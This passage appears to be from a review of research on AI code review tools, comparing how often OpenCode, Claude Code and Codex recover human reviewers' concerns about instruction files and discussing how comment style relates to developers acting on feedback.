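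In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) collected 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised about such files in 446 pull requests. Two coders had checked each concern against later changes, the discussion and the facts. The researchers then ran three AI agents' standard review commands on the same pull requests and had two people judge whether the agents raised the same concerns.

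| Type of concern | Human concerns | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something is missing | 648 | 27 | 22 | 5 |
| A stated fact is wrong | 199 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| The content has little value | 146 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The rule or file may not be justified | 98 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| The content refers to something that never existed | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All types, including others | 1,912 | 75 (3.9%) | 62 (3.2%) | 25 (1.3%) |

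Even together, the three agents recovered only 6.9% of the concerns. Those that all three missed were often substantive. Where the outcome was known, authors had acted on 71% of them, compared with 55% of the concerns the agents caught. Both rates are probably too high because the coders treated an author's response as evidence that a concern was valid.

The study did not test how many of one reviewer's concerns a second human would raise, so the low recovery rates do not measure the gap between people and AI. About a third of the concerns were requests for missing material, and two people could easily request different additions. The matching was strict, each agent ran only once, and the agents received no credit for valid concerns the human reviewers had missed. Codex often wrote only a sentence or so, which suggests that its standard review did little to check these files.

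Yang and colleagues say that missing context cannot explain the results because the agents had the full repository. But the researchers had disabled web access and removed part of the project's history to prevent the agents from finding the answers. Maintainers could use both, along with what they remembered. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 32% of developers said that AI feedback can be incorrect because the AI lacks unwritten project knowledge.

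One of the paper's examples of AI error is also doubtful. Two agents called Java 25 the latest version with long-term support, and the researchers say the agents made this up. But Java 25, released in September 2025, does have long-term support, so the agents may have applied current knowledge to an older change.

### How a comment is written and what it detects

Many of the criteria in the audits concern how a comment is written, such as whether it is clear, gives a reason and proposes an action. Tools now meet several of these criteria more often than people do. In Zhong and colleagues' data, 87.7% of tools' comments on human-written code identified a weakness and suggested an improvement without asking a question, compared with 31.3% of human comments. But the human comments led to changes about twice as often.

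Experts graded 150 review comments for CodeReviewBench. They rated 148 actionable, but only 91 of the comments identified real issues. At least 57 comments (38%) were therefore actionable but described problems that the researchers did not count as real. Rewriting those comments could make them more persuasive without making them correct.

Cynthia and colleagues tested some of the audit criteria directly. They used Llama-3.1-70B to score tools' comments for relevance, clarity and conciseness, as Ben Sghaier and colleagues had done with human comments. The comments developers acted on had the same median scores for relevance and clarity as the comments they did not act on, and a slightly higher median for conciseness (7 out of 10, compared with 6). Clarity may still matter, because the tools' comments may all have been clear enough, and developers might have acted less often on comments as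 bare as "why do we need this?"

Presentation still has some effect. Developers acted on 75.5% of the tools' comments that included ready-to-apply code and 64.6% of those that did not. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), a study of over 22,000 comments by 16 GitHub tools, likewise found that short comments with code were more likely to lead to changes.

A terse human comment can fail these criteria and still raise an important concern. One reviewer of an instruction file asked, "are we certain we want AIs to be using onlyIf?" The reviewer gave no reason and proposed no fix, so the comment would do badly in Lu and colleagues' audit. But the reviewer questioned whether the rule should exist, a type of concern that none of the three agents recovered more than five times in 98.

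In another case, a human reviewer noticed that an instruction file referred to an old directory that did not exist. OpenCode missed the error and listed the file's folder structure as a strength, naming the directories as evidence.
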